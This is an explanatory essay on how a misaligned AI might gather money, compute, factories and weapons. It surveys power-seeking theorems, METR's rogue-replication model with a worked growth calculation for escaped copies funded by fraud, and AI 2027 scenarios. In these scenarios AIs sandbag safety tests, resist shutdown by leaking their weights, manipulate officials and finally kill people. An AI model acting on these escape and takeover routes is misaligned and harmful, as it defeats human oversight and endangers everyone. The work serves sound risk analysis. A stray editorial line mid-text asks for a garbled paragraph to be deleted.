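# How a misaligned AI might compete with humanity for money, industry and military power

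## Why an AI might seek money, factories and weapons

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over the world that people cannot reverse, whether or not anyone dies. Some researchers think a sufficiently capable AI could bring one about. Others think the idea rests on mistakes about how machines come to have goals, or about economics and war. Much of the disagreement is about how an AI could take over. An AI is software, which cannot by itself repair a power station or stop someone from switching the AI off, so anyone who predicts a takeover has to explain where the money, machines and force would come from.

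A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A rogue AI is one that runs and acts outside the control of any person or organisation responsible for it. An AI can be either without being the other. A misaligned system may spend years doing useful work inside its developer's data centre, and somebody may deliberately release a system that behaves as its makers wanted. An AI's weights are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model. Compute means the computer chips and running time needed to train or operate an AI. Copying weights costs almost nothing, but compute is scarce and somebody has to pay for it, which is why money comes up early in this discussion.

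Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish misalignment from misuse, where a person uses AI to cause harm, and from systemic risks, which arise from many ordinary uses of AI without any one system behaving badly. They say real cases will usually mix these categories. Policy documents tend to use the term "loss of control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies to AI systems that operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. This includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists xAI and Naver among the developers whose safety frameworks cover loss of control.

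### Resources as an instrumental goal

The usual argument that an AI would want resources is that things like money, energy and continued operation help with almost any goal, so an AI could seek them without being greedy or hostile. These are called instrumental goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) gives an early version of the argument, describing tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) illustrates it with a robot whose only aim is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to copy itself onto other machines, because the copies would play more games. Space, time, energy and matter would help it play chess too, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care whom it takes them from.

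The standard version of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2012 that certain things raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the common examples: staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, gathering resources and information, improving one's thinking and keeping options open. Most of these count as forms of power.

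Bostrom's sentence moves from "power would help" to "the agent will go after power", but Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats these as separate claims. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because the welfare of others, fairness and the law also matter. Predicting a takeover requires the still stronger claim that many AI systems would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. A system can be misaligned without doing this. Thorstad gives the example of a system that slightly overvalues people's drinking green tea, which would be misaligned but would not worry anyone.

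Worse misalignment might come from training. Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, but the reward can miss what they care about, or the system can learn a goal that fits the training and goes wrong elsewhere. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game, CoinRun, in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. Thorstad replies that such examples come from very simple systems, and that language models understand perfectly well what people mean. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused and gave sensible reasons. This is a fair objection to the idea that an AI would take instructions too literally, but a good answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a system will do over days of work with tools. In the summer of 2026, AI agents being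 tested at OpenAI hacked into another company's servers.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The best-known attempt to make this argument mathematically rigorous is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). It uses a Markov decision process, a simplified world made of states, each with a reward. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count, and the closer it is to 1, the more patient the agent. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues keep the world fixed, vary the rewards, and look for what the optimal policies have in common.

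They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to do well from there, over many possible reward functions *R*:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, an agent stuck forever in a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, while an agent that can choose which of two states to settle in has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

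The main results compare how many reward functions favour each of two actions. Any assignment of rewards to states can be shuffled so that the same rewards go to different states. If one action makes available every option that another does, up to a relabelling of states, and some further options, then under some conditions on the environment's structure, at least as many shuffles favour the action with more options as favour the other. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave, while staying on usually lets it end up in many different states. So for an agent concerned with its average reward over the long run, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Most reward functions also favour staying alive in Pac-Man, including some unrelated to the game's score.

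None of this yet concerns factories or weapons. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they write that they do not formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies disempower other agents. The theorems also cover only optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. The shuffling counts every arrangement of rewards equally, whereas developers try hard to pick good ones.

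Later work relaxed some of these assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results from optimal agents to a wide class of decision-makers whose choices change when someone changes their settings. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers every goal under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been the best available. Training does not test the rewards of states the agent never visited, so swapping those rewards around produces other goals that fit the training perfectly. Suppose the agent then faces an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on, and carrying on gives it access to *n* states that it can return to repeatedly. At least *n* out of every *n* + 1 of these goals then favour carrying on, which is at least nine in ten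 if there are nine such states.

The proof needs a high discount rate, rewards that are never negative and a new situation from which the agent cannot get back to anything it saw in training. It also assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks the goal at random from those that fit. The result depends most on the random choice, an assumption that Alexander Turner, lead author of the original theorems, has since attacked. In the 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner lists both of the earlier papers as examples of "irrelevant counting arguments". The essay borrows a comparison from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Almost all functions that fit a set of practice sums in four-digit addition get new sums wrong, so counting would predict that neural networks cannot learn to add, but they can. Training is much more likely to produce some of the solutions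 that fit than others, and counting the solutions does not show which.

Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion with a different thought experiment, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large closed network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep forever. This network offers more options than the rest of the world, so the theorem implies that most reward functions would send the agent into it. Either the danger is absurdly easy to fix, or counting states is a poor way to predict what a sophisticated agent would do.

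These objections seem to rule out using the theorems to predict that training will produce power-seeking AIs by default.

(The paragraph just above came out garbled; please delete it. The text continues from here.)

The objections are strong reasons not to use the theorems to predict that training will produce power-seekers by default, but they do not undermine the simpler claim that an agent with ambitious long-range goals would find power useful. Tarsney, working with randomly generated goals, finds "an element of truth" in that claim but limited predictive value, because many options cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, since that much power helps with almost any goal. Turner's essay sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents.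 In the comments, Turner agreed that training an AI for a long time on rich tasks and rewarding outcomes "could be a very bad idea", but not that it leads to doom by default.

### From money to force

Whether trained systems will seek power at people's expense is thus an open, largely empirical question. It is a separate question whether a system that did so could succeed, and the possible routes involve money, computers, physical capacity and force.

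An AI with money can rent compute and pay people to do what software cannot. With more compute, it can run more copies of itself to earn more money, design machines, place orders and manage industrial sites. Physical capacity, meaning mines, power stations, factories and robots, lets it make goods, including chips and electricity that it would otherwise have to buy from people who might refuse to sell. The same factories can make weapons, which the AI can use to protect its other assets. Without force, it can only hide, persuade people or move elsewhere if a bank freezes its account, a data-centre owner cuts the power or a government seizes a factory.

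In December 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but physical work still depends mostly on people. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI systems clearly could not yet keep themselves going without humans, which would include repairing the power supply, mining quartz and etching chips.

Scenarios differ in which resources an AI needs and who supplies them. An AI that stays inside its developer's data centre has compute without having to earn money, while a rogue AI has to find its own. An army might give an AI weapons, or the AI might have to build or capture them. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and stay in control while still relying on people for key physical tasks, in which case they would need control over workers more than they would need robots. People may also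 supply these resources for reasons unrelated to what any AI wants. Turner, though sceptical about power-seeking, worries about competitive pressure to automate decisions in the economy.

There are five competing views on whether and how an AI would build up money, industry and military power. One is that an AI that escaped its developer could earn or steal enough to rent computers, copy itself and expand from there. A second is that it wouldn't need to escape, because rival companies and governments would put AI in charge of factories and weapons themselves. Some writers instead expect a sufficiently advanced AI to invent technology so powerful that it could skip the industrial build-up. Others expect AI to depend on human labour for a long time. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee doubts that there will ever be a self-sufficient AI,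 one that could keep running and growing if every human died. The fifth view is that an AI would do better to trade with people or leave them behind. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) proposes that it could cooperate on Earth while building its own industry in space.

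## The view that an escaped AI could pay its own way

One reason to worry about an AI that leaves its developer's computers is that it might make money entirely over the internet, as people already do, honestly and dishonestly. It would start with no bank account, no legal identity and no computer to run on. But if a copy of the AI can earn more than its computer costs to rent, it can pay for a second copy, and the two can pay for more. The AI could then grow without the backing of any company or state.

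METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has done much of the work on this idea. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) named the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation" and defined it to include making money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and using it to get more computing power. The definition does not require the AI to be able to break out of its developer's systems, because the researchers wanted a measure that would still hold if someone leaked or stole the weights and the AI had no need to break out. OpenAI and Google DeepMind drew up similar threat models, which *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares with METR's. All of them treat self-replication as a core ability.

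### How a rogue population could grow

In November 2024 METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which describes how an AI could get out and grow into a large population. First, its weights must leave the developer's control. Thieves might take them, the developer might publish them for anyone to download, or the AI might copy itself out. This is harder than escaping a test environment. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI labs can no longer guarantee to keep agents inside their test environments, but an agent can escape one while its weights stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can still switch it off.

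Escaped copies of an AI need an income. METR estimated that rogue AIs with 5% of the market for business email compromise, in which criminals trick companies into sending them payments, would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They might also earn money legally. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post about agents that copy themselves, lists gig work, prediction markets, entertainment and asking for donations. It argues that agents should be competitive at any task they can do, because they can work for much less than a human.

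A rogue AI would then need to turn its money into compute. It can't sign a contract in its own name, but METR thought it could probably get past basic identity checks by buying through companies. It could also buy the graphics chips sold to video gamers, which by METR's estimate made up about 10% of the computing capacity then available for running AI models. To avoid shutdown, copies of the AI could spread over many small sites. METR consulted specialists and concluded that competent agents could probably keep most of these sites hidden. It found no decisive barrier to the copies growing into a population able to do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

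METR found no step at which a capable AI would be sure to fail, but this doesn't show that one would be likely to get through all of them. An AI that is good at fraud but careless about security, for example, would soon be shut down.

METR nonetheless gave rogue replication lower priority than other threats, and there is a good case for doing so. Even a large rogue population might be small beside the AI systems that companies and governments run, and it would spend much of its effort on survival. An AI that could manage all this could also do damage from inside a company, where it would have far more compute and access to sensitive work. METR's later work has concentrated on the risk inside companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to assess the near-term risk of loss of control across the whole industry. In 2026, as the broadcaster Robert Wiblin explained, METR studied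 how AIs might run without permission inside the companies that built them.

### What one copy has to earn

An escaped AI's growth depends on whether its copies earn more than they cost to run. As an illustration, suppose a server with eight AI chips rents for $24 an hour and can run twelve copies at once, so each copy costs $2 an hour. To break even, a copy has to earn an average of $2 for every hour it runs, including hours spent looking for work or doing jobs that nobody pays for.

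Suppose also that the copies pool their surplus and start a new copy whenever they have saved a month's running costs for it, which is 720 hours at $2, or $1,440. If each copy earns *e* dollars an hour, then

monthly growth = 720 × (*e* − 2) / 1,440

| Earnings per hour | Monthly surplus per copy | Monthly growth | 100 copies after a year | Monthly losses that would stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
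| $2.20 | $144 | 10% | about 310 | 9% |
| $3.00 | $720 | 50% | about 13,000 | 33% |
| $4.00 | $1,440 | 100% | about 410,000 | 50% |

The last column gives the share of copies that the authorities or server owners would have to remove each month, along with those copies' savings, to keep the population level. At $1.80 an hour the population doesn't grow, because each copy loses $144 a month and runs out of savings after ten months.

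Small changes in price therefore have a large effect on growth. If the cost of running a copy fell from $2 to $1 an hour, a copy earning $2.20 an hour would go from 10% monthly growth to 120%, because its surplus would be six times as large and a new copy would need only half the savings.

Growth at these rates could not go on for long. More copies would compete for the same jobs, and companies would get better at spotting the same frauds, so earnings per copy would fall towards the cost of running one. METR's revenue estimate of $200 million a year gives a rough idea of where growth might stop. At $2 an hour, that pays for 100 million hours, which is enough to run about 11,000 copies round the clock and equals the yearly hours of 50,000 full-time employees. To run a million copies on the same income, the cost would have to fall to about two cents an hour. The upper end of METR's range therefore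 seems to require much cheaper models, copies that each do the work of many people, or a much larger income.

The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, an independently written scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, describes a faster and longer expansion. The first wave begins when a developer publishes a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026. The number of rogue copies reaches about 100,000 by that November and about a million by the following April, doubling roughly every six weeks. These are one author's guesses, but the scenario gives useful detail about the rogues. About 70% of the early ones only earn money, and many of them got their instructions and starting funds from people, who take a share of the profits. Another 20% work on cyberwarfare, mostly with state resources. Only 3% have destructive goals, partly because governments target those first.

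Growth like this does not require the original AI to have wanted power. Grey and Segerie argue that if copies differ, those that make money more efficiently, avoid detection better or resist interference will replace the others. The differences must be ones that copies pass on, since selection can't act on identical copies. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* gives an example in which agents leave their descendants notes on what they have learned. One agent succeeds by charging less than the usual price for its work, and its descendants inherit the strategy. Another bids for jobs that are too hard, doesn't get paid and runs out of money. It is unclear how strong this selection would be, since copies could also learn from one another without any of them going bankrupt.

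### Strength in numbers

A rogue AI population that can pay its bills might be only a nuisance, like organised crime. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs of roughly human ability could do far more harm if there were enough of them. The essay assumes that AIs turn on people and coordinate, without discussing why they would turn, and considers whether they could win. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

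The argument depends on the fact that training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes that the first AI able to do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer arrives around 2036, as a single system. Training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computation that went into training could instead run

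10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million copies for a year

This is about 6% of the world's working-age population. If the training run lasted only three months, the same computers could run four times as many copies at once, or nearly 1.3 billion.

The inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computation such an AI would need, and they are very uncertain. The figure used here for the computation needed to run each copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate, with the same amount of training computation, lowers the count to 32 million. If better methods cut training to 10²⁷ FLOP but each copy took as much computation to run as before, the developer would need a much smaller set of computers, and these could run only 320,000 copies for a year. If both amounts fell a thousandfold, the count would stay at 320 million.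 A system that does a lot of computation before each answer needs more computation to run, so there would be fewer copies. The copies' speed matters as well as their number. In *AI 2027*, the leading company runs 300,000 copies of its best model at about 50 times human speed, which is equivalent to 15 million copies at human speed.

The problem with applying this count to an escaped AI is that the developer owns the computers used for training. An AI that stays inside may get hundreds of millions of copies without paying for them, but one that leaves has only the copies it can afford, about 11,000 in the example above.

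Karnofsky expects such a population to grow. It could rent hardware with its earnings and research how to run more copies on the same chips. It could also recruit human allies, by persuasion, threats or honest offers of a share in the proceeds, and have them rent servers and buy property. This would give the AIs a headquarters that officially belonged to people, so the authorities might be slow to see the danger. With more money, the AIs could add factories and build robots and military equipment there. Eventually the site might be dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

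This is the fullest account of how an escaped file could become a rival power, and its later steps are less certain. A group of AIs with today's skills could rent servers through a helpful human. Building an arms factory unnoticed would be much harder, and Karnofsky presents his appendix on the subject as speculative examples. The account also depends heavily on the assumption that AIs would coordinate. Copies of a single model might well have the same goals, but AIs from rival developers might not, and people could use some of them against the rest.

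### Keeping the computers

Stealing money is probably easier than keeping access to computers. A thief can disappear with the money, but a server has to keep running, and its owner can see how much the customer uses. Running more copies of the AI also leaves more payments, electricity use and network traffic for investigators to find. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, compares escaped weights without resources to "DNA in a test tube". It envisages AI agents doing business through legal entities called A-corps, and points out that compute sellers could then choose between an A-corp and a secretive customer with no bank account.

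Some sellers would try to profit from a rogue AI rather than report it. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a cloud provider notices that some odd customers are probably AIs, and someone there copies their weights and sells access to them without telling the authorities. Governments then impose strict identity checks on people who rent computers, and many make it a crime to pay a rogue AI, but some countries welcome the extra labour. Real enforcement would also have to deal with the many untracked AI chips around the world. If the rogues split into separate groups that knew little about each other, finding one group would not lead investigators to the rest. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) similarly argues that a spreading population of agents has "no single off switch".

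These are good reasons to think that a rogue population would be hard to wipe out, but weaker reasons to think it would become large. Governments could stop the growth without finding every copy, as long as they removed copies faster than the survivors could replace them. They could also leave the old chips alone and control who gets new ones, which would put the rogues further behind each year. Even the *Rogue Replication Timeline* predicts smaller effects than its author first expected, because the stolen model at the centre of the story needs so much compute that there could be at most a few million copies.

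### Competing with AIs under human control

An escaped AI would also have to compete with AIs that companies run legally. A company can sign long contracts for cheap compute, use the newest models, and spend nothing on hiding. As more companies sell AI labour, the price of a task should fall towards the cost of the compute needed to do it. A rogue AI with higher costs would then lose money on every job, even if it was much cheaper than a person. This weakens the argument from human wages in *Personality Self-Replicators*.

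The rogue AI could turn to crime, where legitimate companies do not compete, though it would face AI systems that banks and police use for defence. It could also benefit if people were slow to adopt AI. Karnofsky describes a world with plenty of computers but few human-level AIs running on them as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman. A single escaped AI would have little competition for work or server space in such a world. But people who were deliberately holding back AI would probably also closely monitor large purchases of compute.

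An escaped AI could also fall behind newer models, because training a better model takes far more compute than it is likely to have. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, the rogues can only adjust their existing models and improve the software around them. They catch up when someone leaks a stronger model and most of them switch to it. This seems a plausible way to keep up, but it depends on developers continuing to lose or publish their best models.

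A comparison in *What if Agent-4 breaks out* shows that fictional accounts of escape differ mainly in how they deal with this shortage. In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, the escaped copies work with another copy still inside the company, where it can keep improving. In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, the AI seizes a billion devices and trains itself on them. Both stories end in disaster for humanity. In *AI and Leviathan*, weak agents leak onto the internet at a time when progress needs enormous compute, and they cause cyberattacks and political upheaval but do not take over.

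### Whether escape is worth it

*AI 2027* argues that a misaligned AI would probably choose not to escape, even if it could. Someone would eventually notice the escape, and the AI would lose its developer's trust. If it stayed and appeared well behaved, it could take on more responsibility and perhaps design its own successor, with goals that suit it. *How to Count AIs* reaches a similar conclusion on economic grounds, because an agent with legal access to resources gives up a lot by going into hiding.

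*AI 2027* also gives three reasons why it might be wrong. The AI might find it difficult to make a successor share its goals, which would make waiting less attractive. Getting caught might do it little harm, because a company racing its rivals might retrain the copies it still had hastily and badly. Escaped copies could also act quickly and aggressively without asking anyone for approval.

The comparison also changes if the AI expects its developer to shut it down or replace it, since it then has little to lose by leaving. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* sketches a version of the story in which the AI escapes after discovering such a plan. These calculations don't matter if thieves steal the model or its developer publishes it, because it can then end up outside anyone's control without trying to escape.

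## The view that people would hand over the factories and weapons

An AI that stays with its developer can already use the developer's chips, money and reputation. Companies and governments might also give it the factories and weapons it lacks. A company that lets a capable AI run its plants may undercut its competitors, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. If everyone expects their rivals to put AI in charge, caution looks like a losing strategy. A misaligned AI could then gain control by being useful and seeming loyal until people could no longer take back what they had given it, with little need to steal or conquer anything.

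### The Race ending of *AI 2027*

The best-known version of this argument is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced it. The authors wrote the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started over many times. It has two endings, "Race" and "Slowdown", which diverge at a single vote. The authors based the Race ending on what seemed most plausible to them.

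By September 2027 in the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 for its research. Agent-4 is an AI that outperforms any human AI researcher. Training rewarded it for succeeding at tasks and appearing honest, and it ended up wanting to keep doing research and growing, and seeing human rules as an annoying constraint. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs of this. Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when researchers add noise to it, as if it had been holding back, and probes of its internal activity keep picking up thoughts about deception and takeover.

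The team wants to go back to an older model, but the decision falls to a committee of company and government representatives, who know that the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. The other ways to protect the American lead are to sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or to negotiate a last-minute treaty, and both seem extreme. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick retraining removes the warning signs but doesn't fix the problem.

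Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, around the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. In November 2027 the committee gives Agent-5 more freedom, because it promises profitable products, help with lobbying and a decisive win over China. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the US president sees no reason to stop while America is winning. Within a few months Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to most senior officials and has begun to trade favours among them. The authors say the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, since many important people already believed it was safe.

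Agent-5 could perhaps launch a coup at this point, but people could probably still switch it off. They also have nuclear weapons and far more physical capacity than it does. Waiting a few years is a very small loss for the AI compared with the risk of losing everything, so it works through existing institutions and lets people build the machines it lacks.

In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is using AI to develop new drones, missiles and a nuclear first-strike capability. The Chinese AI makes the same argument to Beijing about America. The two AIs have different goals but have agreed to support each other against the humans. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans production and the government waives most regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs to AI come to build the factories, taking instructions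 through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and the rest produces consumer goods and weapons. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

The authors compare this with the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks, and they assume that a million superintelligent managers could carry out such a conversion about five times faster. They estimate that the zones would take about a year to double on their own, and less while they can trade with the rest of the economy. As one reference point, they note that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. By their estimate, Tesla's Shanghai plant weighs well under a million tons and produces 1.5 million tons of cars a year. A car factory doesn't make car factories, though, so this is weak evidence of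 how fast robots could multiply.

The robot economy in the story also seems to grow faster than the authors' own figures imply. They say that economic growth speeds up about thirtyfold, which would cut the economy's doubling time from twenty years to about seven and a half months. If robot output grew at that rate from a million a month, the zones would make about 22 million robots during 2029. Yet by early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. That would take much faster growth, which the authors consider possible eventually.

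In 2029, with both countries full of new weapons, the AIs propose peace. Each country will replace its AI with a shared successor, Consensus-1, meant to want both nations to flourish. According to the scenario, such a swap could work between rivals who don't trust each other, because a side that backed out when the new AI was running on 30% of its computers would have to fight that 30% as well as all of its rival's computers. But this protects people only if they can check what the new AI wants. In the scenario they can't, and Consensus-1 actually serves a compromise between the two misaligned AIs.

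Everyone now knows the AIs could overpower humanity, but Consensus-1 waits, because its success becomes more certain as it gains power, and each peaceful week earns it more trust. By mid-2030 the remaining people are in the way of its factories and solar panels, so it kills most of them with biological weapons and uses drones against the survivors. The war is brief and one-sided because the AI already controls the economy, the weapons and the governments. In the story, people probably had their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, before the first zone existed.

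### Several AIs instead of one

In the Slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way and Agent-4 lets people shut it down. Kokotajlo has since called Agent-4's compliance a flaw, because such an AI would probably find some way to resist. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores what might happen if Agent-4 did resist, in a world where OpenBrain also has two American rivals only a month behind. In this scenario, Agent-4 expects a shutdown, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. It then forms an alliance with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned.

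The American government uses Agent-4 and Elara-3, a rival company's model, to test each other for misalignment. The results are ambiguous, but officials conclude that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down. China freezes its copies as well. Agent-4 has little left to lose, so it spreads its weights across the internet for anyone to run and contacts political leaders in several dozen countries.

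Agent-4 tells foreign governments that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It warns that America will soon build a superintelligence and turn them into client states. It says they needn't trust it completely, since they can watch what it does and switch it off. In response, the US threatens sanctions and offers to share 15% of its AI compute with countries that accept inspections. Its closest allies agree. More than a dozen countries, including India, Brazil, Russia, Iran and Pakistan, refuse because the offer would leave them dependent on the US. These countries start by giving Agent-4 low-stakes work, but as war begins to look likely, many let it control the targeting of drones and cruise missiles. Agent-4 hacks into the military software of governments that hold back.

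In this version the AIs get weapons before they have automated industry, but they still put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%. Much of that chance depends on turning people against each other. They have not gained access to any country's nuclear command systems. Waiting would make their position worse, because the US has far more compute and is using it to improve Elara-3. After an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the US retaliates but avoids a wider war. The two misaligned AIs then offer Elara-3 a deal.

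Under the settlement, DeepCent's AI gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the last quarter, along with Earth, for the US and its allies. The White House knows about the bargain, but other governments are told only of an arms-control treaty.

Countries enforce it by switching off about 90% of the world's AI compute for several months, until factories can supply new chips that run only a jointly designed AI, again named Consensus-1. The deal holds, and people survive and settle other galaxies. But they have permanently lost three-quarters of space, and the Chinese government falls after China's own AI has bargained away the government's future.

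The ending is weak evidence that AIs and people would reach a deal. The scenario's author thinks the deal could also have collapsed into world war, and chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo finds the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though similar things happen quite often in the group's war games. The scenario is more persuasive about why a government might take in an AI that a superpower has declared dangerous. A country that fears the superpower more than it fears the AI has a reason to doubt the warning.

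### Losing control without a plot

People could also give machines this much power without any AI scheming to get it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the deaths of nearly everyone according to who, if anyone, intends to kill. In one of its stories, people at a robotics company are the killers.

By 2029 in that story, private fleets of robots mine and manufacture enough to keep producing more robots. The companies no longer depend on outside suppliers, and governments begin to see them as a threat. Legislatures can't agree on how to regulate them, while employees come to rely on their company for protection and feel more loyal to it than to their country. When foreign spy drones approach one company's site, the company destroys them and, without its own government's permission, attacks the country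 that sent them. Its government responds with force, and fighting spreads between companies and governments in many countries. One company secretly develops a biological weapon, hoping to bargain with its private vaccine, but the bargaining fails and most people die.

Critch and Tsimerman offer this scenario as a possibility to avoid, without giving it a probability. It requires governments to stand by for years while private companies build what amount to armies, even though the companies would need land, permits and customers for most of that time. An authoritarian state would be less likely to wait, and in the story such states effectively nationalise their robotics industries. In another story, governments program their drone fleets to respond automatically when a rival crosses a line. Each response crosses another line, and the leaders can't back down without looking weak.

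Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a more general argument that does not depend on a war or a sudden jump in AI abilities. They start by observing that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so companies have to employ people and sell them things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that the police might refuse an order.

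If AI does this work better and more cheaply, people are needed less. Companies that keep close human oversight lose business to those that don't, and countries that rely on human soldiers and officials fall behind. Governments could then fund themselves by taxing AI companies, which would give them less reason to listen to their citizens, as in some states that live on oil. Voting and regulation might not correct this, because the companies that profit from AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

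Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say over what the economy produces or what the state does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems can outbid them for land, energy and materials. Critch and Tsimerman tell a similar story in which solar panels for machines replace farmland and people starve, though nobody intended to kill them.

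The argument is strongest on relative disempowerment, since people could lose influence without noticing any one decision that caused it. For people to starve, they would have to lose their property and political power as well as their jobs. Owners of land or shares could stay rich in an automated economy for as long as the law protected them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the law depends on a state that still needs its citizens. Making each AI obey its owner would not solve the problem, because the owners would still face the same competition.

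### Whether competition outweighs caution

All these accounts assume that fear of falling behind usually outweighs fear of losing control. There is some evidence for this in AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. So companies are already giving AI much of the work of building better AI, which is the first handover in *AI 2027*.

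Factories and weapons are different because mistakes there are harder to undo. Armies might also take many years to let an AI command their forces. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) describes the American and European defence establishments as rigid, slow-moving and heavily dependent on expensive crewed aircraft, ships and tanks. But according to the same essay, the US has fallen far behind China in robots and drones. That gap could make leaders less willing to wait.

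Generals and presidents also have a selfish reason for caution, since an army that might obey someone else endangers whoever commands it. An appendix to *AI 2027* describes how an official or company executive could use secretly loyal AIs to seize power in a military coup. A ruler who takes that threat seriously would want strong proof of an AI's loyalty before giving it drones, but once convinced would have every reason to go ahead, because robots don't mutiny or refuse orders. Competition therefore matters most when it leads people to accept poor evidence that an AI is safe.

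Suppose a careful committee thinks keeping its AI has a 25% chance of ending in a takeover, and stopping unilaterally would give China a 40% chance of winning the race. The committee considers a takeover twice as bad as Chinese dominance. If Chinese dominance counts as one unit of harm, keeping the AI has an expected harm of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and stopping has an expected harm of 0.4, so the committee should stop.

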